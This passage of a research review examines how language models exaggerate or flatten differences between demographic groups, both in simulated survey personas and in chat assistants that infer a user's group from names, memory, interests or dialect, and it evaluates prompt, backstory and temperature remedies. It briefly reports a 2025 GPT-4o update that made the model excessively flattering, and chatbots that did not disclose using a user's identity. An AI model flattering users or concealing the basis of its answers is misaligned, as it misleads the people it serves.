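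*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) found both patterns in one experiment. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recommended films after conversations in which the user hinted at a race, gender or age, for instance by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration. Some conversations hinted at two identities. Others kept the hints about one of them and replaced the rest with neutral remarks. This let the researchers compare the combined change in the recommendations with the sum of the separate changes.

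The combined change was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate changes. But only 12 interactions across the study remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In one of them, Llama 3 8B recommended more race-stereotyped films when the hints suggested a Black user than when they suggested a White user. The difference was 26 percentage points when other hints suggested a woman and 10 points when they suggested a man.

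Part of the shortfall may be unrelated to identity. Almost any change to a conversation can alter which five films a model suggests, so adding together the effects of two separate changes counts that general instability twice. The survey study double-counts error in the same way.

Yan and colleagues also measured how each hint changed the models' internal activations, which the other two studies didn't do. They then tried to reconstruct the combined effect of two hints from their separate effects. Reconstructions that used both separate effects scored 0.65 on average, where 1 is perfect, and those that used only one scored 0.44. The activations therefore reflected both identities, even though the recommendations changed by less than the sum of the two hints' separate effects. If the same is true of survey personas, a model that answers for a Black Republican as if race had not been mentioned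 may still represent "Black" internally but give it too little influence on the answer.

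## Where the distortion comes from

Caricature could arise at any stage from the training text to the model's answer. Experiments show that post-training can make a model's output much more uniform, and that two open models already made some errors about groups before post-training. Two other explanations are plausible but largely untested. Texts that name a group may give a skewed picture of it, and a group label in a prompt may act as a hint that the group matters to the answer.

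### Texts that name a group

Most text doesn't record its author's race, gender or religion. Wang and colleagues argue that a phrase such as "the Asian person" therefore steers a model towards text about the group, which outsiders write at least as often as members do. This would explain why, when they compared personas with members' own accounts and outsiders' imitations, the White, non-binary and visually impaired personas resembled the imitations. White people seldom mention their own race, and outsiders often discuss the other two groups. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so those results don't independently test it.

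Authors' names often appear with their texts, so a name should bring a model closer to group members' own writing than a demographic label does. In a test of this prediction, replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often had this effect for Black personas, with a few exceptions such as Black men in Llama 2. The effect was less frequent for White personas. However, the surname experiments by Lutz and colleagues suggest that a name also conveys the group less clearly, which alone could make a text less stereotyped.

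Members write about their groups too, but those who mention their membership may not be typical. Suppose 55% of a group hold a view, while 70% of the texts that name the group express it. If everyone writes equally often, then

odds in the texts = odds in the group × (naming rate among holders / naming rate among others).

The odds of holding the view are 55 to 45 (1.22) in the group and 70 to 30 (2.33) in the texts. To produce this skew, people who hold the view need only name their group 1.9 times as often as those who don't. The skew could also run the other way, since people sometimes write "as a Catholic" because they disagree with most Catholics. Wang and colleagues didn't count such texts, so the size and direction of any skew remain unknown.

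OpinionGPT partly tests whether missing information about authorship contributes to the distortion, because it was trained on text by people who present themselves as members of a group. It matches most groups' answers more closely but is no better at reproducing which opinions go together, which gives the explanation some support. However, the Germans who answer questions on r/AskAGerman, one of the subreddits Williams and colleagues mention, are a self-selected sample, so knowing that the writers are German doesn't make them representative of Germans.

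Published survey results in the training text could cause a different error. They usually describe one group at a time, so a model that had memorised them might answer for a Black Republican using the figures for Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether this could explain collapse, where one identity dominates the answer. If it did, collapse should be most common where GPT-4o mini describes the single groups most accurately. They divided about 336,000 comparisons into three levels of accuracy, and one identity dominated at almost the same rate in each (78.5%, 78.0% and 78.7%).

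### A label as a hint

Writers seldom mention a speaker's religion before quoting an opinion on road repairs unless religion is relevant. A model that has learned this pattern would treat a demographic label as a reason for the opinion that follows. But in a survey simulation, the prompt usually lists the same attributes for every question, whether or not they matter.

Some of GPT-4's replies in the study by Wang and colleagues fit this account. In tasks meant only to collect a wide range of ideas, it began replies as a Black woman with "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", and replies as a White man with "Hey buddy". The researchers didn't measure how common such openings were.

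Models may give a group label too much weight simply because the prompt mentions it. The best evidence is that they also overreact to information unrelated to identity, as Bang and colleagues found with news items and Park and colleagues found with experimental treatments.

But that evidence is still indirect. Chen and colleagues showed that labels had too strong an effect on the answers however the answers were coded, which rules out an artefact of the numerical scale. Their result doesn't distinguish a hint in the prompt from a skew in the training text, since either would produce this effect. A further test could present the same label once as the reason for asking and once as a routine entry on a form. A larger effect in the first case would support the hint explanation, because the training text would be the same in both.

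### Does the training loss cause flattening?

Wang and colleagues also blame the training procedure itself. Models learn by reducing a quantity called cross-entropy, which they say rewards the more likely output and so erases variety within groups. This is mistaken. If p(a) is the share of texts that give answer a, and m(a) is the probability the model assigns to it, then

cross-entropy = −Σ p(a) · log p(a) + Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / m(a) ).

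The first part depends only on the texts, so training can't change it. The second part is zero when the model's probabilities match the texts exactly and positive otherwise. Suh and colleagues reduced it when they trained a model on survey results.

In the example, 70% of the texts express the view. A model that assigns the view a probability of 70% has a cross-entropy of 0.61, using natural logarithms. The cross-entropy is 0.67 for a model that assigns 84% and 1.39 for one that assigns 99%. Because the loss penalises a model for favouring the most common answer too strongly, a perfectly trained model would assign 70%, reproducing the skew in the texts without adding to it.

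Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, extend the argument to imperfect models. They measure uniformity by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. The model's value for this chance can differ from the true value by at most the square root of the second part of the cross-entropy. If that part is 0.01, the error can't exceed 0.1, so a model close enough to the lowest possible loss can't make answers much more uniform than they really are.

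Limited data can still reduce variety. Suppose the texts are evenly divided on a view, and two models trained on different small samples give it probabilities of 70% and 30%. The average is correct, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) instead of 50%. Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of small models from scratch on an artificial language, and the models were too varied with the least data and too uniform with most larger amounts. Models might therefore understate the variety within groups that appear in little text, but the experiment contained no social groups.

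A second experiment tested the claim on survey answers. Four post-trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters answered questions from three large surveys on behalf of demographic groups. For three of the models, before further training, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers. After training on more than about 3,000 survey answers, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1, the human level, for every model on every survey. This training largely removed the flattening even though it also used cross-entropy, the loss that supposedly causes it. Very small training sets, however, made one model's answers more uniform. A ratio of 1 shows only that the answers vary by the right amount, and they could still be wrong.

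### How 70% becomes 84%

If the loss doesn't favour the most common answer, something else must make models flatten the differences within a group. One possibility is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09 before rescaling, and the common view's share rises to 0.49/0.58, or 84%. If the model always chose its most likely answer, that share would be 100%.

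In this chain, a view held by 55% of a group appears in 84% of the simulated answers. If 45% of another group holds the view and the texts are skewed equally far in the opposite direction, the gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 40 in the texts and almost 70 in the answers. Variation within each group also shrinks, so the result is a caricature.

Squaring can also narrow a gap. If the model starts with 90% for one group and 80% for another, squaring gives 99% and 94%, which roughly halves the difference. Sharpening always flattens this kind of two-way answer, but it exaggerates differences between groups only sometimes, most clearly when their majorities give opposite answers.

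Low temperature can't explain all the flattening. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and still found too little variety. When they raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, its text became incoherent but remained less varied than human text on three of four measures. The probabilities must already have been too concentrated, and post-training is a plausible cause.

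### What post-training does to variety

During post-training, developers often collect ratings of a model's replies and adjust the model to produce replies that people would rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward for a reply as

reward = true quality + α · log(probability in the base model).

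A positive α means that raters favour typical replies even when the quality is equal. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the base model. Under these assumptions, training to the best possible reward raises the base model's probabilities to the power

γ = 1 + α/β,

before adjusting them for true quality and rescaling. If α equals β, the probabilities are squared, as in the step from 70% to 84%.

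To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same prompt and judged equally correct by raters. The more typical replies tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. This is good evidence of a preference for typical text, though some typical replies may have been clearer or more complete. The estimates also don't show how much a persona's answers would narrow, because they use the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula for γ uses the probability of the whole reply.

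Uniformity also has sources other than ratings. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released versions from each stage of training. The paper compares the meanings of 16 replies to each prompt across 15 tasks. The table shows changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

| Stage | Reasoning version | Ordinary assistant |
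|---|---|---|
| Imitating example replies | −62 | −38 |
| Learning from preferred and rejected replies | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety while learning to imitate examples written by two other language models, before any training on preferences between replies. This stage uses cross-entropy, so the model probably lost variety by learning to match a narrow set of examples. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety.

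The two versions in the table aren't independent, because the assistant was trained from the reasoning version as it stood after its first stage of training. The tasks included summaries, mathematics and stories but no demographic personas. The closest task to that was a set of prompts on contested values, where the reasoning version lost 78% of the base model's variety.

Post-training might also make groups more alike. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested reward models, which score replies during post-training, by adding a demographic group to the prompt. This had almost no statistically significant effect. If scores hardly depend on the group, training on them would do little to preserve real differences between groups, but it wouldn't obviously exaggerate them either.

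### Are base models better simulators?

Kang (2026) argues in *User Simulation via Language Models* that many reported failures come from instructing an assistant to play a person. Kang describes a base model as a "mixture of voices" learned from millions of writers, and says post-training suppresses much of that range. In tests on several conversation datasets, base models were better than post-trained models at predicting what people wrote, and they preserved more variety in wording and meaning.

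Survey-style benchmarks give a different result. The best base model Hu and colleagues tested scored 15.9, while the best post-trained model scored 40.8. Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.3 before post-training and 27.6 after. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict, because continuing a conversation is close to what base models learn to do, while predicting a population's answers to a multiple-choice question rewards following instructions.

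Hu and colleagues tried to separate these effects statistically. They estimated that post-training lowered scores by 1.74 points because it made answers less varied, but raised them by 6.46 points in other ways, probably by improving instruction following. These estimates are uncertain because the researchers collected answers differently from models with and without post-training, but they may explain why a model can become more accurate overall while representing disagreement less well.

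Rennard and Xypolopoulos avoided that problem by giving the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B the same prompt. The prompt looked like a database of survey records, with two completed examples about weather forecasts and commuting, then a third record for the models to complete. The first row below shows how often the base model kept race or religion when it collapsed two identities into one, minus how often race or religion made the larger difference among real people. All figures are in percentage points.

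| | Llama, race | Llama, religion | Mistral, race | Mistral, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −10.8 | −5.3 | −7.3 | −3.6 |
| Change after post-training | +0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | +1.9 |
| Smallest change the test could reliably detect | 5.9 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The base models already neglected race and religion, and post-training made no detectable difference. Using Llama's usual chat format changed its results by at most half a point. Post-training can't plausibly account for most of Llama's neglect. The evidence from Mistral is weaker because it covers only two surveys, and for religion, even a change as large as the neglect itself would be too small to detect.

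The base version of Llama also made groups too different from one another. Its answers for two groups defined by the same attribute, such as two religions, differed by an average total variation distance of 0.19 to 0.23, compared with 0.07 to 0.15 among real people. Random variation in the model's answers probably inflates its distances, but the gap is still some evidence that exaggeration can begin before post-training.

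Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute the neglect of race and religion to norms in the training text. This is plausible, but their comparison shows only that the problem arises before post-training. Testing whether the text is the cause would require training otherwise similar models on different documents.

### What models represent about groups

A base model's output might barely reflect an identity because the model has learned little about it, or because it makes little use of what it has learned. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examined this in Mistral 7B with 169 groups, each defined by two attributes. For every pair of groups of the same type, Robbani compared the distance between the groups' real answers in Pew surveys with the distance between the model's internal activations for them. A high correlation between the two distances means that groups with similar opinions also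 have similar activations.

The correlation was highest in individual attention heads, small components that gather information from earlier words. In the best heads it was about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, after correction for a search of more than a thousand locations. For groups defined by race and religion it was only 0.2 to 0.3. Similarities between the group names themselves may explain part of this weaker correlation, which was no longer clearly significant once Robbani allowed for them.

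Even the better representations had little effect on the answers. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the predicted distribution by less than 2% of the model's error. Robbani also replaced the activations for one group with those for another, layer by layer. This changed the answers most clearly for one of the types of group that the activations represented least accurately, and had no reliable effect in any layer for the type they represented most accurately.

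A simple statistical model using the activations of one attention head produced predictions 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than Mistral's own answers. But its predictions showed almost nothing about which groups agreed more with a particular question. The statistical model was trained on real survey answers, so much of its advantage may have come from learning how people answer in general.

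Internal representations can affect answers when researchers amplify them. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single attention head in Llama 3.1 8B could distinguish political leanings with 90% accuracy, and that altering a quarter of the model's heads reliably moved its answers towards the chosen ideology. Altering that many heads is a much stronger intervention than adding a word to a prompt, so the result doesn't show how much those heads normally affect the model's answers.

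For race and religion together, Mistral's problem seems to come partly from representing the groups poorly. It also responds very little to a change of identity, while larger assistants respond strongly to party labels, so a single cause is unlikely to explain both.

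## Chat assistants that learn or guess a user's group

Most people who use a language model never ask it to speak as a member of a group. They ask for a recipe, a cover letter or help with code, and the model may adapt its reply to the kind of person they appear to be. In this setting, caricature means that the assistant exaggerates how much the preferences of the user's group differ from those of other users.

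An assistant that learns or guesses a user's group can change the tone of its reply, for instance with a more casual greeting. It can also change the content, by suggesting a different restaurant, or the quality, by making more mistakes. Some users may welcome a change of tone or content, but nobody wants a less accurate answer.

### How an assistant learns about a user

In the simplest case, an assistant learns a user's group because the user mentions their age or religion in the conversation. Many assistants also keep a memory of earlier conversations. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which draws on data that users donated, ChatGPT adds to its memory when users ask it to remember something or when it picks out details by itself. Users can review, change or delete what it has stored.

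*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes how such memories reach the model:

input = general instructions + stored memories + the user's question.

A stored fact about a user's religion can accompany their question about road repairs, and the model may treat it as relevant even though the user didn't intend it to be.

An assistant can also guess a user's group from a name, a dialect or a choice of topics, and can store that guess in memory. The memory-building prompt in the benchmark *MemBubble* (2026) instructs a model to record the user's identity and background, including traits it can infer, and to leave out anything it can't support with an exact quotation. This rule excludes traits the model simply made up, but it still allows poor inferences. For example, a model could record that a user is Japanese on the weak evidence of the quotation "I often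 eat miso soup."

A wrong guess may then last. In one experiment in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a model updates its notes on a user over eight rounds, with separate fields for demographics and predictions. It must keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicts them, a rule meant to imitate real memory systems. This makes the notes likely to grow whatever the model does, so the paper treats the experiment as a pilot. Still, the rule would keep a wrong guess that a user is Japanese, for example, because few people say unprompted that they aren't.

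### What changes with a user's name

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, was the first large study of real requests, though the models it covers are now old. It drew on 1.1 million requests that ChatGPT subscribers had sent up to January 2024. The researchers had six models answer such requests again, changing only the user's first name. They then gave GPT-4o pairs of replies, such as one to Mary and one to John, without showing it which reply went to which name. GPT-4o judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

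Chance alone produces some stereotyped pairs. When a user asked for "ECE" projects, the model sometimes suggested education projects and sometimes engineering ones. Even if names made no difference, Mary would sometimes get education while John got engineering, but the reverse would happen equally often. The researchers therefore calculated

net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs.

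For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% in every model on a random sample of requests, and it was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% when users asked for a story, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every type of task. In GPT-4o mini, reversed pairs were only about a tenth as common as stereotyped ones, so chance explains little of the pattern.

Harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when GPT-4o mini got the user's name from memory as when the name came from a profile the user had written. One possible reason is that the message introducing the profile described it as irrelevant to 99% of requests. Developers can also encourage a model to use such information. One instruction in *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, reads, "A personalized response is always better than a generic one."

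Eloundou and colleagues also looked for differences that weren't necessarily harmful. For each feature, the table shows how often GPT-4o chose the reply to the female name when asked which of two GPT-4o mini replies had more of that feature. A figure of 50% means no difference.

| Requests | Feature | Reply to the female name |
|---|---|---|
| All | Simpler language | 52.1% |
| All | Positive and encouraging | 50.3% |
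| All | Additional context | 48.6% |
| Stories | Female main character | 52.7% |
| Stories | More emotion in the characters | 52.1% |

These changes in tone and content are small, and GPT-4o's judgments of simpler language correlated only at 0.48 with people's, so many users might not notice them. GPT-4o's ratings of quality, including accuracy and clarity, did not differ significantly by gender or race.

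Harmful racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. But the low racial rates are less certain because GPT-4o's ratings of harm matched people's ratings less closely for race than for gender. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names.

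In the four models the researchers compared, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common before reinforcement learning, a late stage of post-training, as after it. Post-training also makes models' answers more uniform. This makes the models worse at imitating a varied public, but some uniformity may be useful in an assistant, since two people who ask how to divide 44 by 4 should get the same answer.

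None of this shows what users wanted. A woman who asks for a story may prefer a heroine, but the raters were judging replies to other people's requests. Keeping the request the same also removes two common clues to a user's group, writing style and choice of subject.

### Guesses from a user's interests

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested one of these clues with 14,000 scripted conversations. In each, a simulated user said hello, with or without stating an age, gender, race or social class, and then sent six messages about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some users mentioned things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup or beer, while others mentioned bread or water. Three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) replied.

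The researchers looked for assumptions about the user by asking direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and by making requests in which the user's identity matters. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations which group it attributes to the user.

When users hadn't stated a group, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers to the direct questions. But the share of users that Gemma's probe classified as Asian rose from 7.4% after neutral messages to 98.8% after stereotypically Asian ones. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%.

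The guess could also affect the reply. After one conversation with stereotypically Asian content, the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A clarifying question would have been sensible, because the story depended on which culture the user meant.

The probe figures warrant more caution than the replies. The researchers trained the probes on users' introductions, so after six messages about Asian food, a probe may be detecting the topic rather than the model's assumption about the user. Even in neutral conversations, the probes for Llama and Gemma tended to classify users as children. Real users also rarely send six stereotyped messages in a row.

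When users stated their group, Llama mostly retained that information. Its probe still identified the stated group more than 90% of the time at the end of neutral conversations. Stereotypes made the stated group less reliable as a guide to how a model would treat the user. For example, Gemma could come to treat a user who had said he was a man as a woman if he enjoyed designing clothes.

When the user's request made gender relevant, Gemma's replies then mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often. Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time, but only Gemma's replies showed a consistent effect. A user's own statement therefore usually overrides a guess, but not reliably.

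### Dialect, stated identity and the quality of answers

Programming help is a useful test because a user's background seldom matters to the solution. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) added demographic cues about the user to coding problems and counted how often the responses referred to the user's group. Greetings that did so appeared in 65.6% of responses, and references to the user's experience appeared in 53.0%. Such references were more common on easy problems than on hard ones, much as GPT-4's personas were less exaggerated when the topic was more specific.

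The references also changed between the model's reasoning and its final reply. Greetings were 46.2 percentage points more common in the reply, while mentions of nationality were 21.6 points less common. A user who reads only the reply would notice the friendly tone but not how often the reasoning mentioned nationality. These counts don't measure whether users liked the greetings or whether the code was better or worse.

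Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions less accurately when a profile described the user as having less education or weaker English. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that users' names made no difference to response quality, because a first name reveals little about education, and errors are easier to detect in multiple-choice answers than in open-ended replies.

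Few studies compare an assistant's adaptation with what people in the group actually do. One exception is a 2024 study by Kantharuban and colleagues. According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, it found that chatbots' neighbourhood and college recommendations were a worse match for where Black users actually live and study than for where White users do. When asked, the models also didn't disclose that they had used the user's identity. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the advice was welcome, because where people live depends on rents and discrimination as well as preference.

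Dialect is an uncertain clue to who users are and what they want. *Finding A Voice* (2025) cites an estimate that 80% of African Americans speak African American English, but not all of its speakers are African American. To guess a user's race from dialect, an assistant would need to know what share of the dialect's speakers are African American, which the 80% figure doesn't show. Someone who writes in the dialect may also prefer replies in standard English.

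The chatbots in *Finding A Voice* produce the answer in one step and put it into the dialect in another, which reduces the risk that biases associated with the dialect will affect the answer. People who don't speak the dialect can only guess whether its speakers want this. It therefore matters that *One-Size-Fits-All* (2023), which asked people whether suggested replies should depend on the dialect of a message, also asked whether they spoke African American English themselves.

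### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which describes how the company's assistants should behave, covers assumptions about groups mainly through examples. In one, a user wearing traditional clothing asks on video for dinner recipes. The assistant should ask which cuisines or ingredients the user likes. The document describes suggesting recipes from the culture that the clothes seem to indicate as "presumptuous and potentially offensive".

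The document allows some adaptation. It tells the assistant to treat all demographic groups equally but lets it discuss or celebrate differences. If the assistant's memory shows that a user supports the San Francisco Giants, it may assume that a question about "the giants" means that team. That assumption rests on information about the individual user, whereas the recipes would rest on a guess about a group.

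These rules also separate tone from content. The assistant should use a Mexican accent if a user requests one, but it shouldn't then use a tortilla factory to explain cloud computing. It also shouldn't adopt a Nepalese accent because someone asks about Mount Everest. OpenAI also requires that the facts in an answer not depend on how the user phrases the question. That passage is about flattery, but applied literally it would also rule out giving less accurate answers to people who write in a dialect or in imperfect English.

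The rule behind the recipe example is a guideline, the lowest level of instruction in the document, so context or a user's history can override it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the *Model Spec* in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries mention no change to the guidance on group assumptions, but both updates also included small edits that the notes don't describe.

Age is an exception. The December update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and ChatGPT's age prediction can override the age users give. Adults misclassified as minors can correct the mistake, but there may be no such procedure for other guesses about a user's group.

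A published rule is also weak evidence of what a model does. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* that its models didn't yet fully follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, which the *Model Spec* prohibited.

### What real use can show

Scripted conversations can show that a cue changes a reply, but not how often this happens to real people. The requests that Eloundou and colleagues used can help estimate this for names. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time, and harmful gender stereotypes were rare overall but more common in stories. Memories that users donate can also show which facts a system stores about real people.

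Real requests rarely come with reliable information about who sent them. Eloundou and colleagues didn't know the users' identities; they varied names because names are associated with gender and race. Even a complete record of conversations wouldn't show whether a user would have preferred a different reply.

The evidence is weakest for people with several relevant identities. In the names study, harmful gender stereotypes were most common for White-sounding names and least common for Asian-sounding ones. This looks like an interaction between gender and race, but it could also mean that the models recognised the gender of White-sounding names more easily. First names reveal little about disability or class, so varying names can't test most combinations of identities.

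Neplenbroek and colleagues studied one attribute at a time. Yan and colleagues combined hints about two identities when testing models that recommended films, but their users were simulated and couldn't say which recommendations they wanted. A better study would recruit people who state several identities and ask them to rate replies written with all, some or none of that information. It could show whether an assistant told that a user is a Black woman responds to both identities or drops one, as often happens with survey personas, and whether she wanted it to use either.

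## Remedies that have been tested

Researchers have tested most remedies on simulated survey respondents rather than chat assistants, because surveys provide real answers to compare against. The easiest remedies change only the prompt or a setting, while the most demanding need survey data or further training of the model.

### Changing the prompt

Two simple changes had limited success in Wang and colleagues' tests of 2023 models. Using names instead of group labels often helped with Black personas, but a name doesn't reveal that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision. Raising the temperature made GPT-4 incoherent before its text became as varied as people's.

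Jeoung and colleagues tried three corrections on models from 2024 or earlier. One was a warning that people overestimate the traits that set a group apart. Another asked the model to give reasons. The third showed the model its first answer along with the warning and asked it to revise. To measure stereotyping, the researchers found the answer that most distinguished one party from the other in the model's responses. They then calculated

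κ = (model's share for the party / model's share for the other party) / real share in the party.

The table shows the average κ on the ten political questions from the American National Election Studies. For real people's answers, it was 18.

| | No correction | Warning | Giving reasons | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 115 | 27 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83 | 22 | 22 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69 | 22 | 19 | 41 |
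| Gemini Pro | 45 | 27 | 23 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 17 | 9 | 12 |

The corrections greatly reduced κ in the four models where it was high. In the other two, κ was below the human value before correction, so by this measure they needed no correction, even though both exaggerated Republican positions on average in the same study.

Randomness can also lower κ. Suppose a model gives the most conservative answer 60% of the time for Republicans and 2% of the time for Democrats, a ratio of 30. If a warning makes the model's answers more random, the shares might become 50% and 5%. The ratio and κ would both fall by two thirds, even if the model's representation of the parties were no more accurate.

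Bang and colleagues tested a more direct request on newer models. They reminded each persona that people's opinions often cut across party lines and told it to answer as an individual. The table shows the results on their 14-question survey without and with this reminder. A value of 1 matches real people.

| Ratio to real respondents | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between parties | 1.84 → 1.51 | 1.76 → 1.33 | 2.23 → 1.65 |
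| Spread within parties | 0.91 → 0.84 | 0.56 → 0.47 | 0.41 → 0.33 |
| Variance explained by party | 3.18 → 2.80 | 4.30 → 3.94 | 7.56 → 6.74 |
| Correlation between unrelated opinions | 1.73 → 1.53 | 2.80 → 2.69 | 4.65 → 4.10 |

The reminder reduced exaggeration but made flattening worse. Every persona received the same advice, which may have moved them all towards the same moderate answers. With the reminder, all of Gemma's personas gave the same answer to a General Social Survey (GSS) question about letting an atheist teach.

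### Giving each persona a life story

A short profile leaves most of a person's life blank, and a model may fill the gaps with whatever is typical of the group. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, tried to prevent this with a method called Anthology. A base model writes about 10,000 life stories to answer the prompt "Tell me about yourself". It then answers demographic questions several times as each narrator, which gives a probability for each possible age, race and so on. To simulate a real sample, the researchers match each respondent to the story whose narrator is most likely to share all their traits. They add those traits to the story and ask the model the survey questions.

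Anthology, which gives the model a life story matched to each respondent, was tested on six to eight questions from each of three Pew surveys. With Llama 3 70B, the distance between simulated and real answers was 3% to 10% smaller than with the better of two kinds of short description. With Mixtral 8x22B, it was 5% smaller on one survey but 9% and 35% larger on the others. The larger improvements in the abstract, of up to 18% and 27%, correspond to comparing careful with random matching of stories to people. Even with Llama, the distance was at least three times that between two random halves of the real respondents.

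Anthology depends on base models because post-trained assistants tend to give short, evasive life stories. Bang and colleagues couldn't obtain base versions of any of the models they studied. *Anamnesis* (2026) reduces the work of using the method by providing an open-source platform with a database of stories, but users still need a suitable model.

Kang and colleagues extended Anthology by having base models answer a series of interview questions. A second model rejected replies that contradicted the story so far or contained stray material such as computer code. The researchers produced about 40,000 stories this way, some of them ten times as long as Anthology's average.

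One test used a survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. Members of each party rated their own party about 1.6 points higher than their opponents rated it. When Mistral Small received only a list of demographic questions and answers, the gap in its answers was 0.05 points for the Democratic Party and 0.12 for the Republican Party. Giving the model long life stories raised the gaps to 1.02 and 1.07.

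The base model had therefore understated the difference between the parties, and the life stories helped by enlarging it. Post-trained models usually exaggerate the difference, so this result doesn't show that life stories would help them. In Bang and colleagues' tests, a first-person backstory like the ones Argyle and colleagues used with GPT-3 made the exaggeration worse. On the GSS, the gap between Gemma's simulated parties grew from 1.48 to 1.91 times the real gap, even after the researchers had matched the overall totals.

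A story's consistency seems to matter as well as its length. In another test by Kang and colleagues, on how partisans think the other side sees them, filtering out inconsistent stories reduced the distance from real answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

A persona can also be based on a real person's stated values. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned World Values Survey respondents' answers about matters such as religion and authority into short descriptions. Recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, then used these descriptions to answer other survey questions. In most combinations of model and country, the descriptions produced more accurate average answers than demographic profiles or country names did. The improvement was largest for countries that are poorly represented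 in training text, such as Ghana. Like the two-hour interviews in Park and colleagues' study, this method needs data from individual people.

### Why added randomness can look like a cure

The value personas' answers still varied too little, so Abels and colleagues added a correction. Raising the temperature alone would spread the answers but also pull their average towards the middle of the scale. The correction therefore changes the probability p of each answer r to a new probability q:

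q(r) ∝ p(r)^(1/T) · exp(β · r).

The temperature T controls the spread, and β is set to restore the original average. Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 1%, 4%, 15%, 65% and 15%, for an average of 3.89. A temperature of 2 alone would lower the average to 3.63. With β, the average stays at 3.89 and the standard deviation rises from 0.73 to 0.98. The method can't change the probabilities for a yes-or-no question, because the average determines both of them.

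With this correction, the variety in simulated answers was much closer to that in real ones, even on questions the researchers hadn't used to choose the temperature. But the correction widens each persona's probabilities, so the extra variety comes from less predictable personas rather than from settled differences between them. Abels and colleagues measured average answers and variety, and neither measure can distinguish these two sources of variety.

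Test-retest reliability can. For a simulated population,

reliability = variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance within them),

where the variance within a persona is how much its answer changes when the same question is repeated. Random changes also weaken correlations between opinions. If they are independent from one question to the next, then

observed correlation = correlation of settled opinions × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2).

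Inconsistent answers can hide exaggerated correlations between personas' opinions. For example, two opinions might have a correlation of 0.20 among real people, while the personas' settled opinions have a correlation of 0.40. If the personas' reliability on both questions is 0.5, the observed correlation between their answers is also 0.20, so the simulation appears to match the real public.

Bang and colleagues tested temperature changes, instructions to vary, backstories and several other approaches with Qwen, and adjusted all the results to match the real totals within each party. Reliability was only 33% to 59% of the human level. Real people switched sides on a question in 8.1% of cases over ten days, while simulated respondents switched in 15% to 18% of cases when asked the same question twice. A researcher who surveyed simulated respondents before and after an advertising campaign would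 find changes of opinion that the campaign hadn't caused.

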